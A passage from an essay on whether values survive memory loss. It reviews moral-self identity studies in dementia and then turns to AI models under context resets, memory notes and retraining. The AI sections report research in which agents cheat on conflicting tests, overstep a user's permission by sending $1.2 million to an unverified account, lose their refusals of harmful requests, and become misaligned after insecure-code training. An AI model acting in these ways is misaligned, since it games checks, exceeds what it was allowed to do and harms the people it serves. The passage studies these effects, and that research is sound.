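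Neither study had a record of what the participants had valued before they became ill, so they might have been giving consistent answers that they would have rejected when they were younger. This would not matter much to Jaworska, since on her view a conviction can deserve respect even if the person acquired it during the illness. It would matter a great deal to Dworkin, who thought that the authority of the earlier document came from the values of the person who signed it. If a patient's convictions have stayed the same, her present and earlier wishes will often lead to the same treatment, so the dispute matters most for patients whose convictions have changed. To find them, researchers would have to start asking people about their values years before anyone knows who will develop dementia.

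## The essential moral self: what makes relatives say someone is no longer the same person

Margo's doctors could ask her family whether she is still the woman who signed the document. Families of people with dementia often have a view on this, and what they report is perceived identity. Some husbands and wives feel they are still married to the person they have always known, while others feel they live with a stranger.

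According to the essential moral self hypothesis, people treat moral traits as the most central part of who someone is. If so, relatives should find a patient who has become callous harder to recognise as the same person than one who has become forgetful. The hypothesis is about what people believe, so it could be true even if people are wrong about what makes someone the same person.

### Jim's brain transplant and other invented cases

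*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) tested the hypothesis in five studies of imaginary cases. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash in 2049. Some read that he thought and acted as he had before. Others read that he had lost either his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories of everything before the crash, or his conscience. Without a conscience, he could no longer tell right from wrong or be moved by anyone's suffering. Participants then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

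The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for the Jim who could not recognise objects, 3.7 for both the Jim without memories and the Jim without desires, and 4.8 for the Jim without a conscience. So people leaned only slightly towards saying that the Jim without memories was still Jim, and only slightly towards saying that the Jim without a conscience was not.

One participant doubted that Jim could still be Jim if he remembered nothing he had been taught, because he would then have a different character. But the story said that, apart from his memories, Jim thought and acted as he had before. Strohminger and Nichols stipulated that his character survived the memory loss, so their experiment cannot show whether it would.

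In the second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 60.7, personality traits such as shyness 51.8, desires 40.4, memories 39.2 and perception 37.7. Scores within the memory category varied widely. Losing traumatic memories scored 65.5, about the same as losing empathy, and losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, while forgetting how to ride a bike scored only 20.4. Skills and school knowledge lowered the average, but the three kinds of episodic memory on the list averaged only about 47. A pill that left someone unable to recognise loved ones scored 69.0, higher than all but two of the twelve moral traits. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that people think memories matter mainly when they concern relationships.

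In the other three studies, participants considered a soul that moves to a new body, a person who is reincarnated, and a friend they had not seen for forty years. Moral traits came first each time. In the reincarnation study, participants chose which trait in a pair was more likely to survive. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings, and they chose even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, more often than creativity, the most popular non-moral trait.

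The study of the old friend also tested whether moral change stands out only because it is unusual or because it affects so much else. The results counted against both explanations. Participants thought that rarer changes had less to do with the true self. Changes to attention, planning and learning averaged 38, compared with 62 for moral changes, even though these abilities also affect nearly everything a person does.

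This does not rule out every version of the second explanation. Chen (2017) proposes that a feature defines a person to the extent that it is causally linked to their other features, without assuming that any one type of feature matters most. People may think a friend's kindness has shaped his marriage, friendships and choice of job far more than his attention span has. Moral traits would then matter most because people see them as affecting more of a person's other features, and a memory with equally wide effects could matter just as much.

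Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people attend to moral traits because these predict how someone will behave as a friend, colleague or partner. They add that memory may matter more to the person who loses it than to anyone else. S.G., the painter who could not remember his daughters' births, described himself as "a new me", but his friends might have seen him as the same person.

### The survey of relatives

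Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real patients by surveying members of online support groups for the friends and families of people with frontotemporal dementia (FTD), Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS served as a comparison because it severely disables people, mainly by destroying control of the muscles, but affects the mind less. Of the 248 people who completed the survey, 76 described someone with FTD, 114 someone with Alzheimer's and 58 someone with ALS. Three-quarters described a spouse or partner, and 79 per cent saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

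Asking relatives avoids the problem that patients may not know they have changed, as K.R. did not. It also means the answers describe how the patient seems to someone else.

The relatives rated the severity of each of the patient's symptoms. They then rated 64 traits on a scale from −2 (the patient showed the trait much less than before the illness) to 2 (much more). A separate group of 113 people had already judged how closely each trait was related to morality. Strohminger and Nichols used these judgments to select the 15 traits most related to morality, including honesty, loyalty, compassion and duty. They labelled the 15 traits least related to morality, including curiosity, creativity, humour and energy, as "personality".

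Four questions measured perceived identity. A lower score on the first two, or a higher score on the last two, means that the patient seemed to have changed more.

| Question (shortened) | Scale | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? | 1 to 5 | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? | 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
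| How deep are the changes? | 0 to 100 | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

People with FTD seemed the most changed to their relatives, and people with ALS the least. Overall disability does not explain this, because relatives in all three groups reported similar effects on daily life. The hypothesis predicts this order, since FTD does the most damage to conduct and empathy.

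The differences are less stark than the phrase "no longer the same person" suggests. Relatives of people with FTD gave an average answer in the middle of the scale when asked whether the patient was the same person underneath. The gap between Alzheimer's disease and FTD was 0.45 standard deviations, less than half the gap of 1.05 between Alzheimer's disease and ALS. Alzheimer's, though known mainly for memory loss, had also made people seem very different. The averages cannot show whether this was because of memory loss or other changes.

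### How the statistical model works

To separate the symptoms, Strohminger and Nichols used structural equation modelling, which has two parts. The first estimates an underlying score for perceived identity from what the answers to all four questions have in common, because no single question measures it perfectly. For example, one wife might take the word "stranger" more literally than another. The model does the same for the 15 moral traits and for the 15 personality traits.

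The second part estimates how closely perceived identity change is associated with each of seven variables when the other six stay the same. The variables are moral change, personality change, amnesia, aphasia (loss of language), apraxia (difficulty carrying out deliberate movements), depression and length of illness. Results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. The coefficient for moral change was 0.73, so if two patients differ by one standard deviation in moral change and match on the other six variables, the model predicts that their perceived identity change will differ by 0.73 standard deviations.

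The coefficient for amnesia was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Aphasia had a small but reliable coefficient of 0.15, perhaps because people recognise each other partly by how they talk. None of the other four had a reliable effect. Together, the seven accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change.

Strohminger and Nichols also ran separate models for the two dementias.

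| Patients | Moral change | Amnesia | p-value for amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three diseases (248) | 0.73 | −0.03 | .627 |
| FTD only (76) | 0.80 | −0.10 | .409 |
| Alzheimer's disease only (114) | 0.517 | 0.28 | .097 |

For FTD, they measured moral change by four symptoms instead of traits: antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, loss of social inhibitions and apathy. Apathy is a doubtful choice, because an apathetic person may still care about others. However, the pattern was the same when they used the 15 moral traits.

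### Memory in Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's disease model is the most relevant to memory, but its result is the least clear. The paper's text gives the coefficient for morality as 0.56, while its results table gives 0.517. Both figures indicate a substantial link, so the discrepancy matters less than the coefficient of 0.28 for amnesia.

A p-value of .097 means that, if amnesia had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur about one time in ten. That is above the usual threshold of one in twenty, so the result is too weak to claim an effect, but it is not evidence that there is none. The 95 per cent range, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.05 to 0.61. Amnesia might therefore have made no difference to whether relatives saw these patients as the same people, or it might have mattered as much as moral change.

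*Neurodegeneration and Identity* reports in its abstract that amnesia has "no measurable impact" on whether someone seems the same. This is a fair description of the whole sample, where the corresponding range is only about −0.14 to 0.09. But the whole-sample model used a single rating of each patient's amnesia, and errors in rating a symptom usually make its link with anything else look weaker. In the Alzheimer's model, the researchers combined five ratings, including those for episodic memory and personally meaningful information. This better measure of memory produced a larger coefficient, though the model also covered a different set of patients, which could explain the increase.

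Strohminger and Nichols also entered the five memory ratings as separate predictors, and none had a reliable effect. This is weak evidence against an effect of memory, because the ratings were closely related. Even if memory as a whole mattered, each rating would explain little once the model accounted for the others. The sample was also small for this method. The researchers cite a recommended minimum of 200 people, and only 114 were describing someone with Alzheimer's disease.

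The moral ratings could also partly reflect memory loss. Forgotten promises can lower ratings of duty and trustworthiness, just as they lower ratings of conscientiousness. In the Alzheimer's group, ratings of trustworthiness correlated less strongly with the other moral ratings than in the whole sample, as we would expect if some relatives gave patients lower ratings because they could no longer rely on them to remember things. *Putting your money where your self is* points out that the line between moral and other traits is unclear, using conscientiousness as an example.

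### A changed person or a different individual

A woman who says that her husband has become a different person still believes he is the man she married. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many experiments fail to separate similarity from identity. Identical twins are two people despite being very similar, and a man of eighty is the same person he was at twenty, though he may have little in common with his younger self. On this view, participants who denied that the patient was still Jim meant only that Jim had changed a great deal.

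De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply with the case of Bob, who is kind at twenty but later robs shops and kicks dogs. In a reversed version, a cruel Bob becomes kind. The two Bobs change by the same amount, so if people were judging only similarity, they should give the same answer about both. Instead, they usually say that the improved Bob is still the same person and the corrupted Bob is not. De Freitas and colleagues think that people believe in a morally good essence, which emerges when someone improves and disappears when someone becomes cruel. They say that passports follow a person's legal identity, which depends on superficial facts such as having the same body and date of birth.

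In their answer, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people see moral decline as the bigger change, but deny that anyone therefore thinks the original Bob no longer exists. People also say "I'm just not myself today", and nobody takes them literally. Starmans and Bloom allow that severe dementia may be different, and that people may then think a person has gone while the body survives.

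Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings of "same". *Tas pats* means the same individual, and *toks pats* means the same in character or quality. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, describe a study in which Berniūnas and Dranseika explained this distinction to Lithuanian speakers, who were then more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. So at least some of the English answers about amnesia are probably about similarity. The same test would be worth running on the Jim who lost his conscience. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One—but not the same*, also argue that the several ordinary meanings of "same person" cast doubt on the experiments in English.

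### Duties to a partner who has lost memories or morals

Everett and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking about duties. A man has special obligations to his mother because of who she is, and he still has them if she dyes her hair. Everett and colleagues reasoned that people should feel less obliged to someone who has lost their conscience if they think that person is literally someone else, but just as obliged as before if they think the person has only changed.

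In their first study, 290 Americans each thought of someone close to them, such as a husband or a sister. They then read that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, the two patients were mentally unchanged, had lost all their memories or had lost their consciences. Both later fell ill, and there was only enough medicine to save one.

| | No mental change | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
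|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patient is really the partner | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Would save neither patient | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Participants were also less sure that the patient with the partner's brain was really the partner when the patient had lost their conscience than when they had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues take these answers as a sign that participants were thinking about identity as well as similarity.

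The answers about the medicine may have another explanation. Someone who thinks neither patient is his wife still has a reason to give the medicine to one of them, since otherwise two strangers will die instead of one. Nearly a third of the people who read about memory loss said neither patient was their partner, yet almost all of them would have saved somebody. People who let both patients die when neither had a conscience may have thought the patients dangerous or their lives not worth saving. In that version, the patients had also stopped caring about the people they used to love and did not react when the scientist threatened to torture those people. A woman can feel she owes less to a husband who no longer cares whether she is tortured, and still think he is the same man.

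In the second study, 288 participants could instead take one of the patients home and provide care until death, or leave both in hospital. This time, the type of loss made no reliable difference to whether people thought the patient was still their partner. Losing memories and losing morals each reduced their sense of duty to care for the patient by about the same amount, compared with no mental change. Everett and colleagues had expected to repeat their earlier result and say they do not know why they didn't.

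They also question whether the two senses of "same person" can be fully separated. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is how strongly a person's later mind is connected to the earlier one through memories, beliefs, attitudes and character. These connections make someone more similar to his earlier self, and on Parfit's account they also link the stages of one life. Urminsky and Bartels similarly doubt that most people ever think about numerical identity alone, and give the example of someone thinking about an elderly relative who has lost much of her mental function.

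Starmans and Bloom are probably right that few people think a patient has literally been replaced, but that may not make the survey any less useful. Gligorov and Langston argue that continuity of the self requires only enough similarity over time, and that a doctor could use this standard to decide whether a patient's advance directive still applies. Similarity is also more relevant to whether values survive. Nobody doubts that Molaison was the same individual after his operation, but the interesting question is whether he cared about the same things.

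### When people change for the better

The case of Bob raises a different difficulty, because the hypothesis says that moral traits matter most but not that good ones matter more than bad ones. In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia found that a moral change for the worse made someone seem more like a different person than a change for the better did.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that participants thought moral improvements reflected a person's true self more than moral declines did. Lee and Feldman repeated the work in 2025 and found the same pattern, with an effect about half as large.

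Moral improvement still seems to affect whether people see someone as the same person. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of several projects, reports that moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. In the study of the pills, the highest score was 73.6, for a pill that removed psychopathy, which would presumably make someone better. Moral traits can therefore be central to how people recognise each other, even if people treat decline as a bigger break in identity than improvement.

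The asymmetry makes perceived identity a biased measure of whether someone's values have stayed the same. If Piccioni, the Italian doctor who lost twelve years of memories, really did change from a harsh boss into a kind one, his values changed as much as those of a kind boss who became harsh. But his family might say he had become himself again, while the other man's family might say they had lost him. The survey of relatives was unlikely to reveal this problem, because dementia seldom makes people kinder.

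Observers may also react to a loss of self-control rather than a change in what someone values. A commentator in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work gives the example of a considerate woman who starts doing whatever seems fun at the moment. People may say that she is not herself, though she has not developed a selfish character. William Hirstein makes a similar point there about Phineas Gage, who may have become disinhibited. Many people with FTD lose self-control in this way, and relatives could easily rate them as less decent and less dutiful for that reason.

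### Relatives as witnesses

The relatives in the survey were all volunteers whom Strohminger and Nichols found through support groups. A man who feels his wife is much the same as ever may have less need of such a group, so the averages may overstate how often dementia makes people seem like strangers. Another 66 people started the survey but did not finish, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

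A more serious problem is that the same person rated both the supposed cause, moral change, and the supposed effect, identity change. A woman whose husband shouts at her every evening might feel that she no longer knows him. In that mood, she might also rate him as less honest, loyal and generous than before, although he has never lied to her. Her answers would link moral change to identity change even if she had inferred one from the other.

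Two features of the survey limit this worry. General resentment should also have lowered her ratings of her husband's humour and creativity, yet personality change had no independent effect on perceived identity. His diagnosis did not depend on her opinion of him, and perceived identity differed between the diseases in the order the hypothesis predicts. But resentment may still affect moral ratings more than others, since people who feel wronged tend to doubt a person's decency before his creativity.

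Resentment could also lead relatives to say that the patient is no longer the same person. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral change went with a worse relationship between patient and relative (coefficient 0.59), but the direct link fell to 0.06 once they added perceived identity to the model. They concluded that relationships suffer because the patient no longer seems to be the same person. However, a marriage could go wrong first, and the wife could then start to feel that she is living with a stranger. They tested this order and found weaker links, but every relative had answered only once, and the strength of a link cannot show which change came first. To establish the order, researchers would have to question the same families repeatedly from the time of diagnosis.

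In *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity … influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, Lewis and Riley (2021) gave questionnaires to 35 people caring for a husband, wife or partner with dementia. One questionnaire measured whether carers felt that the relationship had continued or that something different had replaced it, and only part of it concerned whether the patient still seemed the same person. Carers felt less continuity if the patient showed difficult behaviour, such as aggression, or needed more help with everyday tasks. Memory problems and depression made no reliable difference.

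This agrees with the larger survey about memory, but only weakly. The answers to the memory questions were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale, and with 35 people the researchers could count on detecting only large effects. Aggression may also come from confusion rather than bad character. The essential moral self hypothesis does not predict the link with everyday tasks. Lewis and Riley suggest that needing help may reflect how much a person has changed overall. Even so, the partner of the most dependent patient in the study felt as much continuity as the typical carer.

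Interviews suggest that relatives outside the mostly English-speaking countries in the 2015 survey describe similar experiences. In *Navigating dementia care*, a study of families in Lima, a woman recalled that her husband had always been loving and respectful until his behaviour changed completely. Carers there spoke of relatives becoming "a different person". These accounts show that changed conduct can make someone seem a different person to relatives, but not how its effect compares with that of memory loss.

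Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, successfully replicated the 2014 thought experiments and extended them to compare morality with ideology and religion, so the original result is unlikely to be a fluke. The replication does not settle what participants mean by "the same person", since people can give the same ambiguous answer twice, and it does not test the model of real patients.

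### Whether values outlast memory

The survey does not show that values survive amnesia, even though patients with worse memories did not seem less like themselves once the model took moral change into account. If memory loss wore away people's values, patients who forgot more would become less honest and less kind, and their relatives would find them harder to recognise. This would appear in the model as an effect of moral change, because the model estimates the effect of amnesia among patients who have changed morally by the same amount. The coefficient for amnesia could then be close to zero, as it was, even though forgetting had caused the moral change.

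To test this possibility, researchers would have to check whether patients with worse amnesia had also changed more morally. They could start with Strohminger and Nichols's data, which are public. A link would still be hard to interpret, because a disease that spreads through the brain can damage memory and conduct separately. Patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus would give a clearer answer.

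Perceived identity also depends on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits give less extra weight to moral information when they judge identity, and sometimes give it no extra weight. Two sisters could therefore agree about everything their father now does and remembers but disagree about whether he is the same man. Their disagreement would reflect a difference between the sisters and would have no bearing on what his values are.

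These studies give good evidence that people rely heavily on moral traits to recognise someone they know. But relatives' sense that a patient is still himself cannot show whether he has kept those traits after losing his memories.

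## Clearing an AI model's context or stored memories

Most of the patients discussed so far had lost more than their memories. An AI model allows a cleaner test, because starting a new conversation clears its context but leaves its weights unchanged. If the system keeps notes between conversations, however, part of the model's character may be in those notes.

### What a reset removes and leaves

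Suppose a small firm uses an AI model to pay its suppliers. An email that seems to come from a supplier gives new bank details, which is a common form of fraud. The model is about to send £4,000 to the new account when the owner stops it. She tells it to ask her before paying any account for the first time. The model agrees and follows this instruction for the rest of the day.

The owner's rule, her reasons and the model's agreement exist only as text in the context. The model uses this text whenever it writes a reply, so the rule can affect everything it does that day. The next morning she opens a new conversation, which contains only the developer's standard instructions. The model may now pay a new account without asking, because the rule is not in its context.

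The reset does not change the weights. If training made the model somewhat wary of changed bank details, it was wary before the owner gave her rule and will remain so after the reset. It also keeps its manners, its knowledge of fraud and its faults, including any tendency to flatter people that it acquired in training.

When a conversation becomes too long, the software often replaces the older part with a summary, a partial reset that engineers call compaction. The owner's rule then survives only if the summary includes it.

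### The comparison with anterograde amnesia

A model after a reset is in some ways like Molaison. He kept the vocabulary and general knowledge he had before his operation, but greeted people he had met many times as if they were strangers. The model can work with far more than thirty seconds of conversation, but once the text is gone, it too has only what it had before the conversation.

The comparison fails for learning. Molaison slowly learned the layout of his new house, and Boswell learned to associate particular people with pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Their brains changed a little with each experience, but a conversation does not change a model's weights. The owner could correct the model every morning for three years, and it would still need the same correction the next day. Developers may use old conversations to train a later version, but that training changes the weights.

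Molaison's courtesy could have faded over the decades, so it is informative that Corkin reported no such change. A model that is equally polite after a thousand resets doesn't provide similar evidence, because it has the same weights each time and its politeness could not have faded.

A reset is also reversible if somebody has saved the text. Researchers can copy a conversation, ask a question in the copy and then delete the copy, leaving the original unchanged. Nobody could do this with Molaison, who may have learned some of his answers from hearing the same questions repeatedly.

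### Models that describe their own behaviour

At the start of a new conversation, a model can describe itself only from its weights and any instructions the developer supplies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested how much such descriptions can reveal. According to Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff's *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Betley's team trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions. The models could later describe the behaviour without being shown the examples again. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives one such description: "The code I write is insecure."

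This resembles D.B.'s trait self-knowledge. He could describe his traits without recalling anything he had done, and these models could describe a tendency without having the training examples in their context. The experiment also comes close to the test that Juskenaite and colleagues wanted, in which someone describes himself just after his personality has changed, before he can learn about the change. Nobody had told the models what they were like, whereas Cochrane might have heard from his family that he was quiet.

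A model's correct description of its own inclinations does not show that it examined them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model was enough to produce such a description. The same adjustment might change both what the model does and how it describes itself, without the description depending on the behaviour.

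Vaugrante and her co-authors tested whether models' ratings of their own harmfulness match their behaviour. They trained versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 original, harmful and corrected models, actual and self-rated harmfulness correlated at 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the correction.

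Some of this has a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil, and if it was harmless before the training, the wrong answer is "evil". This explains less about the models trained on insecure code, which also rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did. The smaller models resembled K.R. in one respect. After the corrective training, they again described themselves as mostly harmless, but their answers were still more harmful than they described.

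In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, for example whether they would give in when a user disagreed with them, and found very little self-knowledge. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. So the models seem to have relied on general knowledge of AI systems. They may be able to report a large change from recent training, but their descriptions are a poor guide to how they differ from other models.

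### Drift within a conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after a ten-round debate with another model. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated answers. In tasks where the choice of action implied a view, it changed 40.6 per cent of its choices. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent of its stated answers but 40.0 per cent of its actions, so measuring its stated answers alone would have understated how much it changed.

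Models often disagree on these questions, so the answers may not have been firm to begin with. But GPT-5's agreement with a statement moved by an average of 29.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than slight wavering. It can also be reasonable to change one's mind after a good argument. But a person can keep the new opinion after the debate, while a model returns to its old answer in the next empty context, however good the argument was.

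In this experiment, clearing the context restores the model's original answers by definition, because the researchers used an empty context as the baseline for measuring change. With the same weights and the same opening text, the model's replies differ only by random variation.

Drift can depend on the subject of a conversation and need not be a gradual change of character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of three open models answering as ordinary assistants with their activity when playing other roles, such as a ghost or a hermit. The researchers used the difference as a scale and followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved much further away when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

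The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on this scale, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Much of the drift is therefore like the difference between how a person talks at a funeral and at work. It can still matter morally, because in a separate test one model was more likely to give a harmful answer to a second message if the first had moved it away from the assistant end of the scale.

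*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in 57 real sessions, most of them programming work. It compared a model's answers after a real session with its answers after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model chose Python after the real session but said after the filler that it had no preferences. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

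The questions covered manner and stated preferences, not honesty or kindness, and a change such as saying it likes Python does not make a model less moral. The size of the effect also depended on which AI model scored the answers. Across the 57 sessions, some models' scores showed drift on average, while others' showed a change in the opposite direction.

Compaction did not reliably undo the drift. Over 169 compactions, the average change was only −0.03 points. A short reminder restored the assistant manner in nearly all the models the researchers tested, but it included a statement that they had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gave them the expected answer. Starting again from nothing would remove the drift, but also useful information. Ding and colleagues found that text from a real session helped models continue the same task, probably because it contained details such as file names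 and error messages.

Some models drift back towards their trained behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises research in which models began to neglect their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and in some cases returned to their default behaviour. The owner's rule could therefore lose its effect during a long day, even though it was still in the context. Starting a new conversation with the rule would then make the model more careful. But drift does not always happen. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people particular values and found that few moved away from their early positions over repeated conversations.

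### When part of the character is in notes

The owner may prefer an agent with a memory store. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works. When a message arrives, the software looks for relevant notes in the store and gives them to the model along with the recent conversation. After the model replies, the software may add to the store or revise it.

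In the payments example, the store might contain the note "Ask the owner before paying a new account." A context reset doesn't remove the note, so the agent can still follow the rule the next morning. Wearing also had a diary, but he did not believe his earlier entries, whereas an agent will often act on a note without any sign of doubt.

Some systems put values in the notes explicitly. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation for studying how agents change, each agent has a profile that lists its values and moral boundaries, which it can edit during the simulation. Researchers can compare the profile with a fixed copy of the original to see what has changed.

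*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that human identity survives brain damage because it depends on several things, while an agent's identity depends on a single memory store. This may be true of an agent's projects and its history with particular users, but the argument leaves out the dispositions in the agent's weights, which remain when the store is cleared.

A written description of a character also does not guarantee matching behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates "Paul", an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped responding as Paul although the record of having been Paul remained. The case is a little like that of S.G., who relearned that basketball had been his passion but showed no sign of caring about it.

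### How notes can change an agent's conduct

Even notes from harmless conversations can lead an agent to behave badly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a case similar to the firm's, in which a user told an agent to go ahead with a clean-up task without checking with him. The agent made a note not to ask for confirmation, and later sent a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. The researchers also gave models programming tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions. Notes from harmless conversations raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, but barely affected Claude Fable 5's. How much notes change an agent's conduct therefore depends partly on its weights.

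In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's private life affect unrelated professional work. In one case, a note that the user skimmed novels led an agent to choose a quick check of a large product catalogue when the task needed a thorough one. Across eight models, such notes worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the important settings, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral notes. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to maximise the effect, so these figures do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

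Records of an agent's own work can also weaken its refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a programming agent's refusals of harmful requests fell by 45 per cent after it built up notes on solving problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became steadily less safe as they stored records of carrying out harmful tasks. Storing only records of refusals made them safer, but they completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much.

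It is unclear whether any of these agents had acquired new values. The agent that sent the payment run may still have been disposed to do what its users wanted, but applied one user's permission too widely. Its mistake would then resemble that of the woman with Alzheimer's disease who took groceries for a food bank without paying, meaning well but misunderstanding the situation. Whether the agent's values changed matters less to a firm that has lost $1.2 million, because the firm relies on the conduct of the whole system, including the notes.

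### What happens when the notes are deleted

Suppose the owner deletes every note and opens a new conversation. If the agent's caution about new accounts came entirely from its weights, it will be as cautious as before. If it came entirely from the note, the agent will pay the next new account without asking. If it came from both, the agent may still be suspicious of changed bank details, but it will no longer know that this owner wants to approve every new account.

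Deletion can also improve an agent's conduct. If the note had said not to ask for confirmation, deleting it would let any caution in the weights take effect again. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested something similar by giving agents memory stores that already contained misleading notes. Unsafe behaviour was much less common without the notes.

Deleting only some of the text may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick and decisive answers. The agent also collected memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another AI model scored the agent's answers to five difficult problems, including a suspicious payment.

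| Description of itself | Memories | Score for quick, decisive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the 5.0-point rise in the score (3.4 points) remained after Tallam restored the description. The agent was now described as careful but often did not act that way. The memories contained evidence that users wanted quick answers, and the agent may have been trying to please them, so its behavior does not have to be a hidden trace of its former character.

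In a second test, with two other models, Tallam used 50 notes about technical questions unrelated to decisiveness. After he restored the first description, the answers still differed from the originals about as much as they had when he changed only the description. Adding almost any text to the context might therefore change a model's answers, and Tallam accepts that this test cannot separate the two explanations. Removing the notes as well would return the agent to its starting point, because the model would then receive the same text as at first.

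### Asking an agent to forget

Wiping the whole store is simple, but the owner may want to remove one bad rule and keep the suppliers' addresses. She might just ask the agent to forget the rule. Xie and colleagues tested 135 such requests in 50 long simulated conversations, using six memory systems and up to three underlying models. A system passed only if it had stored the information, stopped revealing it even under trick questions, kept unrelated memories and could still learn similar facts.

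No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent). The standard was strict, because one wrong answer meant failure. But even on the simpler test of whether the agent still gave the information when asked directly, no system succeeded in much more than half of cases.

The systems failed in different ways. One could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as another memory. Another summarised each part of a conversation once and never revised the summary. A third sometimes deleted far too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget. Replacing an old fact with a new one usually worked at first, but trick questions often brought the old fact back.

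These tests concerned facts about users, and values may be harder to remove. An agent's habit of paying without confirmation could come from a dozen notes about different jobs, none of which states it as a rule. The most similar requests in the test were to forget a whole category of information or everything from a certain period, and the systems handled these among the worst. The owner would do better to inspect the stored memories herself, or to wipe them and then add back the facts she needs.

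Deleting a note also fails if the weights contain the same thing. An agent might lose a note that Paris is the capital of France and still answer correctly because it learned this in training. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this for facts by training small models to look them up in an outside store, without training the models to predict them. Editing the store can then remove a fact. If developers could store honesty the same way, anyone who could edit the store could remove it too.

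## Rolling an AI model back, or removing the episodes that formed it

Wiping an agent's notes leaves its training intact. To undo that training, developers have to change or replace the weights. They can do this in several ways, each of which leaves the model with different dispositions.

### Four operations on one disposition

Suppose a model learns honesty from 20 lessons. Its honesty starts at 0, and each lesson closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, just as in the example of the patient's growing liking for the kind nurse. After n lessons its honesty is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.88 after all 20. The developers then learn that lesson 12 contained somebody's private letter, and they want to remove it.

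| Operation | What the developers do | Honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the record | Erase the letter from their files | 0.88 |
| Rollback | Load the checkpoint saved after lesson 5 | 0.41 |
| Retraining | Train again with the other 19 lessons | 0.86 |
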